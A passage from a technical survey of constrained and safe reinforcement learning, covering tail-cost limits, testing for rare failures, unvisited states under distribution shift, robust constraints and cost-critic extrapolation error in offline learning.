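The tail costs are between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In eight of the nine rows the mean is also over budget, so an ordinary evaluation would have shown a problem. Only CPO was within budget on average but far over it in the tail, and it had learned little of the task. SAC-Lagrangian showed the same pattern in a later test on a box-pushing task, with a mean cost of 8 and a tail cost of 76. This is close to the maximum possible ratio of ten, so nearly all the cost came from a tenth of the episodes. SAC-Lagrangian had also learned little, with a return of about zero.

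Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter constraints. The first used a critic to predict whether a violation was coming and, in most versions, pursued reward only in states that looked safe. The second included the remaining budget in the state and replaced reward with a penalty once the budget ran out. The third, a Lagrangian method, adjusted its multiplier using the worst recent episodes instead of the average. The fourth predicted 32 quantiles of future cost for each state and action and penalised the highest ones.

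Tetteh and Fleming made 38 training runs, 29 on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1. With all four kinds, return fell towards zero as the penalty on cost grew, while the tail cost stayed above about 130 and often rose. They suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through to do its task, so any penalty that discourages entering hazards also discourages doing the task. A timid robot can also be unsafe, since a robot that stops inside a hazard incurs a cost at every remaining step. The evidence is limited because each configuration had a single run, and only 17 policies on PointGoal1, one of them unconstrained, went through the full test.

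### When the tail can be controlled

The results were much better on four of Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tested their algorithm, OQ-SAC, which penalises the highest quarter of the future costs it predicts. While collecting data, it also shifts actions towards those that might have a high reward and a low cost. On three of the tasks, its tail cost was within budget in every run. On the fourth, it was within budget in four of five runs and reached 28.3 in the other. With the HalfCheetah body, OQ-SAC had a return of 2,868 and a tail cost of zero, compared with 3,255 and 597 for SAC-Lagrangian.

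Removing either of OQ-SAC's special features still left the tail cost within budget on the two tasks where this was tested. Training SAC-Lagrangian with a lower budget, 10 on one task and 5 on the other, also kept the tail cost within the original budget, though only in a single run on each task. This is not surprising, because lowering the mean cost also lowers the highest possible tail cost. A mean of 2.5 or less guarantees a tail cost of at most 25. But OQ-SAC failed on all four navigation tasks in the same comparison, with tail costs between 204 and 468 and returns below 5.

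Tetteh and Fleming conclude that a policy's tail cost can be controlled when the policy reliably produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. In one test, all of OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah episodes stayed within budget, with a median return of 2,931. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe. Their explanation nearly restates the result, because any policy with a tail cost within budget must keep at least 90% of its episodes within budget. It does suggest that, before tightening a constraint, it is worth checking whether the agent has already found a way to do the task safely.

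They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16, the return fell to 6.8 and the tail cost reached 397. The run with two hazards did not fit this pattern. Its return was slightly negative and its tail cost was 116, although 94% of its episodes were within budget. They trained only once per setting, and no run had a tail cost within budget.

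This leaves the cause of the difference unclear. At least one method controlled the tail on each speed-limit task, but none did on any navigation task. The two kinds of task differ in many ways, including how randomly the hazards are placed. Most of the main comparisons used three training runs, and each run's tail cost is an average of only ten episodes.

### Why rare states are also learned badly

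A rare state has little weight in the average and also supplies little data. If the delivery robot damages something on 1% of its trips, the probability that 100 trips pass without damage is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In a batch without damage, the only visible difference between pushing on and braking is that pushing on earns more. An algorithm that learned from that batch alone would make pushing on more likely.

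The cost critic has a similar problem. Training reduces its average error over the data, so errors on ice count for little if few of the data come from icy trips. A network can have a low average error if it predicts ordinary roads well and treats ice much like a wet road. Even a direct count of damage is imprecise. In n trips with a damage rate p, the expected number of damaging trips is np, with a standard deviation of about √(np). At a damage rate of 1%, 1,000 trips would include about ten damaging ones, give or take three. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the expected number would take 10,000 trips.

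As a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer bad episodes to learn from, which makes the shortage worse. Gao and colleagues observed that episodes with extreme costs became rarer as training progressed. Focusing on the tail also leaves less data for each update. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) note in *BCPPO* that policy updates based on sampled tail episodes can become noisier in proportion to 1/α, where α is the fraction of episodes in the tail. By that rule, an update based on the worst 1% of episodes could be ten times as noisy as one based on the worst 10%.

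### Testing for failures that seldom happen

The same shortage limits testing. If a policy fails with probability p, it completes n independent episodes without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. For the delivery robot, 100 trips without damage show only that the damage rate is probably below 3%, when the true rate is 1%.

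The rule of three also shows how little current driving tests can establish about rare accidents. Li and colleagues' 2026 comparison of driving policies used 2,000 simulated drives per scenario. Even if a policy had completed all 2,000 in a scenario without a collision, its true collision rate there could have been as high as one in 670. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagined a manufacturer that considers one at-fault accident worse than the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The manufacturer would need 300 million miles without such an accident to be 95% confident that the car is worth deploying.

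Uesato and colleagues gave an early demonstration of searching for rare failures instead of waiting for them. One of their agents, a simulated humanoid, had to stay on its feet. After fewer than 300,000 training episodes, the typical final agent fell about once every 110,000 episodes. Random testing would therefore have needed more episodes than training did to have a 95% chance of finding a single fall.

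Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, so they used the records of those falls to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting position. To test the final agent, they drew many possible starting positions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell. The typical search took 33 episodes instead of 110,000. In a driving simulator, it took five instead of 1,000.

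Failures found this way do not directly show the failure rate, because the test deliberately selects hard cases. *Importance sampling* corrects for this. If the test selects a starting position 100 times as often as it would normally occur, each failure from that position counts as one hundredth of a failure. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues could estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three using 15,000 episodes, compared with about 510,000 for random testing. Random testing also found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid they compared, so it could not rank those 36.

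The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways similar to its earlier versions. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method would not be enough if the failures were completely different. It also searches only starting positions that the simulator can produce.

### Learning the shape of the tail

Similar ideas can help in training. An ordinary cost critic predicts one number, the expected future cost. Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), the algorithm that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, also predicts the variance. It assumes that future cost follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, which gives a formula for the tail cost:

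CVaR_α = Q_C + k_α · √V_C

where Q_C is the predicted mean, V_C is the predicted variance, and k_α depends only on α. For α = 0.1, k_α is about 1.75. WCSAC uses this tail cost in place of the mean, both to choose actions and to adjust the multiplier λ.

Real costs can be far from Gaussian. If 90 episodes cost zero and ten cost 100, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 30, so the Gaussian formula gives a tail cost of about 63 instead of 100. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) warn in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* that the Gaussian version may underestimate cost, and they propose one that learns the quantiles directly. They found this version more conservative and better at controlling risk in complex tasks.

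The 2021 paper's definition of safety requires the predicted tail cost to stay within budget at every step, which would forbid the delivery robot from continuing when it reaches ice. But the algorithm adjusts a single multiplier using the average over stored states, so icy states again count only in proportion to their share of the data. The critic also can't predict costly outcomes until some appear in its training data. If every icy trip so far has ended well, it has no basis for predicting a heavy tail on ice.

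Independent tests of the Gaussian version gave mixed results. Tetteh and Fleming wrote their own implementation, which kept the tail cost within budget in every run on two of the four speed-limit tasks, but its return on one of those two was −683. On another task, its tail cost averaged 180. Hou and colleagues also wrote their own implementation, and its average return was below zero on all three navigation tasks.

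*Extreme value theory* offers a way to estimate the far tail from episodes that are only moderately bad. For many distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a sufficiently high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. Gao and colleagues use this in an algorithm called EVO. They fit the distribution to episodes with above-average cost, then add a high quantile of the excess to the predicted cost in an update similar to CPO's. With σ = 5 and ξ = 0.2, for example, the 90% quantile of the excess is 14.6. If the budget is 25, the mean cost then has to stay below 10.4. A heavier tail leads to a larger safety margin.

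Over six runs per task, EVO brought the average cost below the budget of 25 and kept it there. Gao and colleagues describe this as zero constraint violations, but their training curves show averages, and individual episodes can still exceed the budget. As few as 10 to 20 samples were enough to fit the tail on two navigation tasks. EVO gets more samples by reusing old episodes and reweighting them to match the current policy. The fit can be poor when extreme costs are close to normal ones, because the theory applies only above a high threshold.

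A test from finance shows more clearly what extrapolation can add. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) trained neural networks to hedge a stock option whose payoff is usually small but occasionally very large. Some networks minimised the sampled loss in the worst 0.1% of cases, and others minimised an extreme-value estimate of that loss. The two kinds performed almost identically in 100,000 ordinary test scenarios. In scenarios drawn only from the most extreme 0.1% of option payoffs, the average loss was 17.5 with the sampled estimate and 10.0 with the extreme-value estimate.

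The approach needs moderately bad outcomes to extrapolate from, and the worst outcomes must follow the same pattern. The option's losses vary in size, but the delivery robot's cost per trip is either 0 or 1, so there is nothing to fit until the first damage occurs.

### Warning signs without a tail estimate

Two other methods avoid fitting the tail. Hou and colleagues' BCPPO algorithm trains five cost critics from different starting weights and leaves out a random fifth of the data for each critic at every update. It then penalizes actions on which the critics disagree, because disagreement may mean that data are scarce. An option-pricing formula sets the penalty, which with the default settings is about 0.002 times the standard deviation of the five predictions.

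Unlike WCSAC, BCPPO can become cautious before it has observed any harm. To check this, Hou and colleagues removed one region of the data, retrained the critics, and measured how well their disagreement identified the missing region. Disagreement scored between 0.10 and 0.17 higher than when they removed the same amount of data at random, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But critics can agree and be wrong. If the delivery robot has crossed ice ten times without damage, all five critics may predict that crossing ice is safe.

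Across 175 training runs on five tasks, none of the six other methods had both a higher average return and a lower average tail cost than BCPPO on any task. But in 17 of the 30 comparisons, BCPPO was better on one measure and worse on the other. On one walking robot, its return was 773, compared with 3,498 for PPO-Lagrangian, which had a higher tail cost. The costs were artificial, and Hou and colleagues added occasional spikes to test the methods. Each policy had only 20 test episodes, so its tail cost for the worst 5% was the cost of its single highest-cost episode.

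BCPPO multiplies the penalty by the same λ that controls mean cost, so the penalty disappears whenever λ is zero. This can happen when the average cost is well within budget, even if the worst episodes are not. On one task, λ was above zero in only 0.1% of recorded updates, so the penalty can hardly explain BCPPO's result there.

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of recent episodes with a distribution that the designer considers safe. It divides each episode's cost by the budget and caps the result at 1. The reference distribution specifies how many episodes should have zero cost, how many may reach or exceed the budget, and how the rest should be spread in between. SteinGate measures how far the observed costs depart from this distribution, using the Stein discrepancy for costs between zero and the budget. Having more zero-cost episodes or fewer violations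 than the reference does not count against the policy. If the departure is small enough, the policy is next updated to increase reward; otherwise it is updated only to reduce cost.

Chemingui and colleagues compared SteinGate with CPO and EVO over the last fifth of training. The return in the table includes only episodes that stayed within the budget of 25.

| Task | Method | Episodes within budget | Return in those episodes |
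|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 25.8% | 19.2 |
| PointGoal1 | EVO | 98.8% | 3.7 |
| PointGoal1 | SteinGate | 98.7% | 9.8 |
| CarGoal1 | CPO | 25.7% | 22.9 |
| CarGoal1 | EVO | 99.7% | 3.2 |
| CarGoal1 | SteinGate | 99.8% | 12.7 |

These results look better than those of Tetteh and Fleming, who found no policy that kept tail cost within budget on PointGoal1. They did not test EVO or SteinGate, and they trained for at most a million steps, compared with ten million here. They also measured tail cost rather than the share of episodes that went over budget. If 1.3% of SteinGate's episodes went over budget and each had the maximum cost of 1,000, its tail cost for the worst tenth could be as high as about 150. SteinGate also cannot detect this during training, because it treats costs of 26 and 1,000 alike.

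SteinGate also can react to violations only after observing them. Chemingui and colleagues tested it with 8, 16 and 32 episodes per update and found that it enforced the average limit each time. But a failure that occurs in 1% of episodes is absent from 72% of batches of 32. If the other costs in such a batch look normal, SteinGate continues to optimize for reward.

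## Unvisited states: what training leaves undecided

A failure in one episode in a hundred still influences training, even if many batches miss it. But neither a smaller budget nor a limit on tail cost determines what the agent would do in a situation that never occurs during training, because that situation has no influence on it.

### Zero weight in every total

Return and expected cost are sums of rewards and costs over states and actions, weighted by the occupancy measure x(s, a). If a policy never reaches state s, then x(s, a) is zero for every action, and the rewards and costs in s drop out of both sums. Two policies that never reach s and differ only there produce the same episodes, so they have the same return, expected cost and tail cost, and the same Lagrangian at every λ. These measures can't be used to rank one policy above the other, however much harm one of them would do in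 s.

Suppose the delivery robot's long road crosses a stream, where the robot can drive through a ford at a cost of 1 or use a bridge at no cost. The best policy always takes the short road, so its expected cost is 0.01 whatever it would do at the stream. If the short road then closes, the robot takes the long road on every trip, and its expected cost becomes q, the probability that it drives through the ford. That probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and a cost of 1 is a hundred times the budget.

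The learning updates leave the same gap. The slope of the Lagrangian with respect to π(a | s) is

x(s) · [Q(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

where x(s) is the share of time spent in s and Q_C(s, a) is the expected future cost. If x(s) is zero, so is the slope. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) describes this effect for reward: when only a few states carry reward, a policy that visits none of them has a zero gradient, however poor it is. A cost critic would still output a prediction for the ford, but no data from the ford would correct it.

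In a policy stored as a table, with a separate entry for each state, q would keep its starting value. In a neural network, the same weights determine behaviour in every state, so training on roads and ice also changes q. The new value depends on the network's architecture, its random starting weights and which training situations the stream resembles. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained nine networks in the same way, from different starting weights, to reach a goal on a small grid without stepping on lava. On one unfamiliar grid, the average of the nine networks favoured a safe move, but one network acting alone would have stepped into the lava.

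### How well the premises hold

The argument matters only if the agent later reaches a state that it never reached in training. This cannot happen if the environment stays the same and the policy has no chance of reaching s, but training covers only a sample of the states that the policy could reach. Suppose there are 1,000 unusual road situations, each of which arises on one trip in 100,000, so that about 1% of trips include one. After 10,000 training trips, the robot will have met only about 95 of them. About 0.9% of later trips will include one that it has not met, which makes these unfamiliar situations together nearly half as common as ice.

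Exploration shrinks the unvisited region. A robot that picks a road at random on 5% of trips takes the long road on 2.5% of them and soon reaches the stream. States several unusual actions away are much harder to reach. If a robot picks one of four actions at random 10% of the time, it takes any particular unplanned action with probability 0.025, and five particular ones in a row about once in 100 million attempts. *PC-PG* (2020), which adds directed exploration to policy-gradient learning, notes that policy-gradient methods can find the best policy when training covers the states widely, but that their gradients often vanish otherwise.

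Limiting harm during training can also reduce exploration. If the robot always drove through the ford, taking the long road on 2.5% of trips would add about 0.025 to its expected cost, more than twice the budget. An algorithm that keeps every training policy within budget would have to make the robot take the long road less often until it learned to use the bridge.

Taken literally, the argument would cast doubt on almost every policy with continuous states, because even on a flat floor a robot hardly ever returns to exactly the same position and speed. Yet robots trained in Safety Gym reach goals in layouts they have never seen. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and the right action usually changes little over a few centimetres. The risk therefore depends on whether an unvisited state resembles the visited ones in the respects that affect harm. The stream might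 look much like a wet road, and a policy that generalises well from wet roads would then drive the robot into the ford.

More varied training also helps. Kenton and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents trained on 10,000 small grids generalised perfectly to new ones. The new grids had the same rules, however, and designers usually couldn't supply nearly that many environments from the real world.

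### New frequencies, new layouts and new dynamics

A policy can exceed its budget without meeting any new state. If ice appears on 20% of trips instead of 2%, the delivery robot's expected cost rises from 0.01 to 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, ten times the budget. Training determined what the robot does on ice, but that behaviour met the budget only because ice was rare. If no sequence of events becomes more than k times as likely as it was in training, the expected cost is at most k times the budget, because cost is never negative. In the ice example, k is 10 and the expected cost reaches this bound. For an unvisited state, no finite k exists because the state's probability rises from zero.

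New layouts change where an episode starts but not the rules. Kenton and colleagues studied this case in five-by-five grids, each with one lava square and one goal. They counted stepping on lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure. Their standard agent, a deep Q-network, learns Q(s, a) and takes the action with the highest value. After training on 1,000 grids, it still stepped on lava in some new ones. Averaging nine networks reduced these catastrophes. A classifier that blocked dangerous actions also reduced them, but with more than 100 training grids it left more of the new grids unsolved.

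Averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a platform game in which a bad jump lands the agent in lava several steps later. When five agents had trained on only ten levels, disagreement among them helped predict a fall one step ahead. It helped less for predictions further ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

These agents were small by current standards and learned from a fixed penalty for touching lava, not a cost constraint. But a constraint on the training grids would not necessarily have revealed the problem. Kenton and colleagues found that agents could perform perfectly in training and still fail dangerously in new environments. An agent that never touches lava in training already satisfies a cost budget of zero.

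New dynamics change what an action does. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) gives the example of a car merging into traffic. If the surrounding drivers become faster or more aggressive, the same manoeuvre from the same position can have a different result. Such changes can also take the agent into states it would never have reached before. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests driving agents on new road layouts and on traffic that varies outside the training range. Safety limits based on forecasts of traffic conditions substantially reduced collisions outside that range and generally worked on the new layouts.

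### Eight algorithms and new patients

Kwon and colleagues tested changed dynamics in their diabetes simulator, where the observations and actions stay the same but each patient's body responds differently to insulin. Their targets were glucose in range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient, but none of those seven met either target on the new patients. Their time in range fell to 74–78%, and their risk index rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. Test episodes lasted seven days, compared with one day in training, which may account for part of the decline.

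Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter that checks actions at run time without retraining the policy. The filter takes the policy's most likely insulin doses, combines each with every meal option, and uses a learned model to predict blood glucose for up to two hours. If the prediction falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold, the filter makes that combination less likely. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates. The model adapts to a new patient by reweighting a shared set of predicted glucose curves to fit that patient's recent data, which training could not provide.

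The table shows changes in time in range, in percentage points. CUP corrects each update that breaks the constraint, and CRPO alternates between raising reward and lowering cost.

| Algorithm | Change on new patients, no filter | Filter's effect, type 1 | Filter's effect, type 2 with pump | Filter's effect, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −10.6 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | −11.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
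| FOCOPS | −12.7 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | −10.4 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PCPO | +2.0 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −10.1 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | −8.9 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −8.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |

For patients with type 2 diabetes and a pump, the filter raised time in range to 95% with CPO and 93% with PPO-Lagrangian. It helped patients without a pump less, and made their glucose fluctuate more under PPO-Lagrangian, RCPO and TRPO-Lagrangian. Time in range with PCPO stayed below 46% in every group, because the filter mostly adjusts the probabilities of actions that the policy already proposes. A simpler filter with fixed rules often did worse than no filter. Its large insulin corrections pushed glucose too low, which triggered extra food and sent glucose up again.

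Kwon and colleagues also prove a guarantee against low glucose. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the model never overestimates glucose by more than ε during the prediction period. If the filter blocks every action with predicted glucose below 70 + ε, any action it allows keeps real glucose at 70 mg/dL or higher with probability at least 1 − α. The threshold of 80 corresponds to ε = 10. The model's average error was only 2.8 mg/dL, but this does not show how often the error exceeds 10. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the predictions. The theorem only partly covers the filter they tested, which discourages actions instead of blocking them and suspends its predictions between 60 and 80 mg/dL to avoid overreacting.

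### Limits based on the size of the change

Another approach is to calculate in advance how much a change could raise the cost. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots that train in a simulator and then work in the real world. Let V_C(s) be the expected future cost from state s in the real world. The calculation has two steps.

1. The real cost of a policy minus its simulated cost equals γ/(1 − γ) times the average difference between V_C at the real next state and V_C at the simulated next state. The average runs over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator.
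2. Suppose V_C changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two states, a condition known as *Lipschitz continuity*. The difference in step 1 is then at most L · W. Here W is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the simulated next states to match the real ones.

Together these steps give

real cost ≤ simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) · (average W)

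With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and an average W of 0.01, the real cost can exceed the simulated cost by about 1. The states in this average all come from the simulator, so a state that only the real robot reaches affects the bound solely through L. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that harm changes gradually between familiar and unfamiliar states. At the edge of a cliff, moving one centimetre can raise the future cost from zero to a very large value, which makes L so large that the bound is useless. Without an assumption of this kind, data from other states cannot limit the cost of a new one.

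L and W are unknown without data from the real system, so SPiDR, an algorithm by As and colleagues, replaces them with an estimate. From each state, it runs several simulators with different physical properties, such as friction, and adds a penalty to the cost when their predicted next states disagree. This requires the disagreement among simulators to reflect how far they are from reality. If they all omit the same effect, their predictions could agree and still be wrong. In one test of this kind, though, SPiDR was the only method to stay within budget. The test used a simulated race car with some effects that the training simulator left out.

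SPiDR extends *domain randomisation*, the common practice of varying the simulator's physical properties during training. Domain randomisation alone can miss a dangerous case because it averages costs across simulations. If nine simulated surfaces have a cost of 2 each and a tenth has a cost of 30, the average is 4.8, within a budget of 5, but the real surface may be like the tenth. As and colleagues compared the two methods on a real remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. Domain randomisation met the budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both machines, while SPiDR met it on both. SPiDR also performed better on the car's task because its slower driving avoided overshooting the target. The comparison used only five trials per policy on the car and ten on the robot.

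Tomashevskiy proposes a similar bound for changing traffic:

P(violation) ≤ α + Lδ

where α is the violation probability under the old conditions and δ is the size of the change. If α is 1%, L is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is 6%. It assumes that transition probabilities and costs change gradually with traffic conditions, and Tomashevskiy gives only a sketch of the proof. The driving experiments did not test the bound directly. They tested a method that becomes more cautious when it forecasts a large change. In the 1,000 steps after a change in traffic, the share of unsafe steps fell from 6.9% to 4.4%. Conditions changed on about half of all steps, so these windows do not measure recovery from a single change.

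### Requiring the budget in every plausible environment

A designer can also require the policy to stay within budget under a range of dynamics. A *robust constrained Markov decision process* replaces the fixed transition probabilities P with an *uncertainty set* of possible values for P. The agent must maximise its worst-case return across the set while keeping J_C within d for every P in it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the unconstrained version, describes the set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data.

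Suppose the designer of the delivery robot allows for ice on anywhere from 2% to 20% of trips. The constraint is tightest at 20%, where the robot can push on in at most 0.01/0.2 = 5% of its encounters with ice. If ice appears on only 2% of trips, the return is 9.81 instead of 9.9, a small loss for protection against a tenfold increase in ice.

The guarantee holds only if the real environment is in the set. A set that varies only the frequency of ice does not limit what the robot does at the ford. If the designer thinks of a road closure and adds an environment in which the short road is closed, the robot is allowed to drive through the ford on at most 1% of trips.

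RRPO, the algorithm for the robust problem in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, lowers cost whenever the worst-case cost is over the limit and otherwise optimizes reward. Its convergence proof assumes that there are no unvisited states, because every policy, under its own worst-case dynamics, must visit every state with at least some fixed minimum probability. Starting episodes in states drawn at random from the whole state space would satisfy this assumption, but that requires a simulator that can put the agent anywhere. The guarantee also leaves an error proportional to the size of the uncertainty set.

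One RRPO experiment closely resembles the two roads. On a four-by-six grid, a short path to the target runs beside dangerous squares, and a longer path avoids them. The grid was slippery only during testing. RRPO learned to take the longer path, while a similar algorithm without an uncertainty set took the short one. In *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens and Nitanda (2025) look for the worst case by training the transition probabilities as an adversary that lowers the Lagrangian while the policy raises it. They report significant improvements in robustness tests.

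### Training on generated scenarios

Training can target unfamiliar states instead of guarding against them. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) first train a policy in the ordinary way. They also train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images of states into a few numbers and can generate new images from them. They then draw two boundaries in this compressed space, one strict and one lenient, around the states from which the policy appears safe. They treat states between the boundaries as tentatively unsafe and continue training from starting positions that tend to lead towards them.

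Prashant and Easwaran measure progress by using 1,000 sampled episodes to calculate lower and upper bounds on the probability that the policy breaks its safety rule. The table compares methods of continuing the training on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, a task in which the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart.

| Method | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 11–41% | 21–48% |
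| Generated scenarios | 9–18% | 10–15% |
| Ordinary training | 20–45% | 21–43% |
| Random actions (epsilon-greedy) | 22–48% | 19–52% |
| Random disturbances | 12–51% | 12–51% |

Random exploration did not lower the upper bound on either task, which suggests that it rarely reached the states that mattered. Scenario generation reduced the upper bound by more than half on both tasks and gave a higher average reward than ordinary training. But the upper bounds of 15% and 18% would be far too high for a task where a violation could injure someone.

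The bounds assume that the episodes sampled in training represent those in use, an assumption that Prashant and Easwaran call trivial. It fails whenever conditions change, and the method of choosing starting positions does little to help because it selects from episodes that have already occurred. Prashant and Easwaran also describe a version that places the agent directly in generated states, which requires a highly configurable simulator. But the autoencoder learns from states the agent has encountered, and the method searches for new ones near those. If the delivery robot has only driven on the short road, the generated scenarios are likely to contain more ice but no ford.

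## Cost critics outside their data

In an unfamiliar state, an agent can only rely on what its networks learned elsewhere. It usually predicts harm with a cost critic Q_C(s, a), which can be badly wrong about states and actions missing from its data. Agents tend to pick actions whose costs the critic underestimates. This is a problem for off-policy Lagrangian methods and is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has only a fixed log.

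### How one error spreads

The simplest way to train a cost critic is to compare its prediction with the cost that followed in the log. That measures the policy that produced the log, however, not the new policy that the agent is learning. To judge the new policy, the critic uses *bootstrapping*. For each logged step from s to s′ with cost c, training moves Q_C(s, a) towards

c + γ · Q_C(s′, a′)

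where a′ is the action that the new policy would take in s′. The cost c comes from the log, but the second term is the critic's own prediction. If the log contains nothing like a′ in s′, no recorded cost has ever corrected that prediction. Its error there is called *extrapolation error*.

Suppose a′ would cause a collision with a cost of 1, but the critic predicts 0.2. If γ is 0.99 and the earlier steps cost nothing, the target for the step before s′ is 0.198 instead of 0.99. Ten steps before s′, the predicted cost is 0.18 instead of 0.90. The log records all ten steps correctly, but the predicted cost of each is 80% too low. Fitting the targets more closely doesn't help, because the targets are wrong.

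A cost critic that is only roughly accurate may do less damage than one used outside its data. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) stopped training its cost critic after 20%, 50% or 80% of the usual steps and found only slightly more violations. But the experiment left the data unchanged, so it does not show what happens when the data have gaps.

### Why the policy finds the errors

If the critic's errors were as often too high as too low, one might expect them to cancel out. They do not, because the policy chooses its actions by looking at the predictions. Suppose there are ten unlogged actions in some state, each with a true cost of 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of the ten estimates is about right. The lowest, however, is 1.54 standard deviations below the mean on average, which gives

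0.5 − 1.54 × 0.3 = 0.04

An agent that picks the action with the lowest predicted cost expects almost no cost but incurs a cost of 0.5. With 100 such actions, the lowest estimate would average −0.25, although cost can never be negative. The bias added by selection depends on how much the errors differ between actions, and would be zero if they were all the same.

A Lagrangian method picks actions with a high Q_R − λQ_C, where Q_R is the predicted return and Q_C the predicted cost, so both influence the choice. Suppose the predicted returns of the ten actions have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen action's predicted cost is then on average 0.13 too low at λ = 1 and 0.44 too low at λ = 10, because a larger λ gives predicted cost, including its errors, much more weight. Raising the penalty on harm therefore also makes the agent more likely to choose an action because its predicted cost is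 too low.

Neural networks can make large errors of this kind. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that common networks tend to extrapolate in a straight line outside their data. If predicted return is rising at the edge of the logged actions, it keeps rising beyond them. In four datasets, the logged actions averaged 62% to 84% of the maximum possible size, while the actions with the highest predicted return were at 95% to 99%. These tests used reward critics, but a cost critic built in the same way could make the reverse error, with predicted cost falling steadily towards untried actions.

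Online learning can correct such errors, but correcting an underestimated cost requires a violation. The agent takes the action, incurs the cost and then adjusts its estimate. An overestimated cost may never be corrected, because the agent avoids the action. Overestimated rewards are less worrying, since correcting one usually takes only an attempt that earns less than expected. An offline agent gets no such feedback on costs or rewards until it is deployed.

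Cost critics can underestimate costs even with online data. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) compared predicted with true costs for CPO and the PID Lagrangian method and found underestimation in both. Its remedy stores high-cost states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost around them, so the agent must reach such states before the remedy can work.

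Some methods make their cost estimates deliberately cautious. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps four cost critics and trains them towards the higher of two randomly drawn predictions. *LexiSafe* (2026) uses a training loss designed to avoid underestimates, and COX-Q, the algorithm by Li and colleagues, discards the lowest predictions. In the example with ten actions, taking the higher of two independent estimates for each action would raise the lowest result from 0.04 to about 0.30, which is still well below 0.5. Critics that learn from the same log are also likely to share some errors.

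### Unseen actions, unseen states and missing labels

An offline agent can leave its data by taking an unlogged action in a familiar state or by reaching a state that the log does not contain. Many methods deal only with unlogged actions. This also keeps the agent closer to familiar states, but small deviations add up. If a policy has a 1% chance of departing from the logged behaviour at each step, about 63% of 100-step episodes will include at least one departure, and the states that follow may be new.

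The log may also contain few violations or none. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, give the example of a robot whose operators stop it whenever it is about to hit something. Every recorded state satisfies the constraint, including the last one before each stop, when the robot was moving too fast to avoid the obstacle by itself. Because every recorded cost is zero, a critic trained on this log does not learn that these final states are infeasible, meaning that no policy could have satisfied the constraint from there on.

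Some logs record violations without labelling their causes. A supervisor who presses a stop button marks one moment in an episode, but the mistake may have happened several seconds earlier. Labelling the cost of every step would take far more work. Other logs have no cost labels at all. For these, *OSIL* (2026) infers costs from episodes that people have marked as undesirable.

### The DSRL datasets

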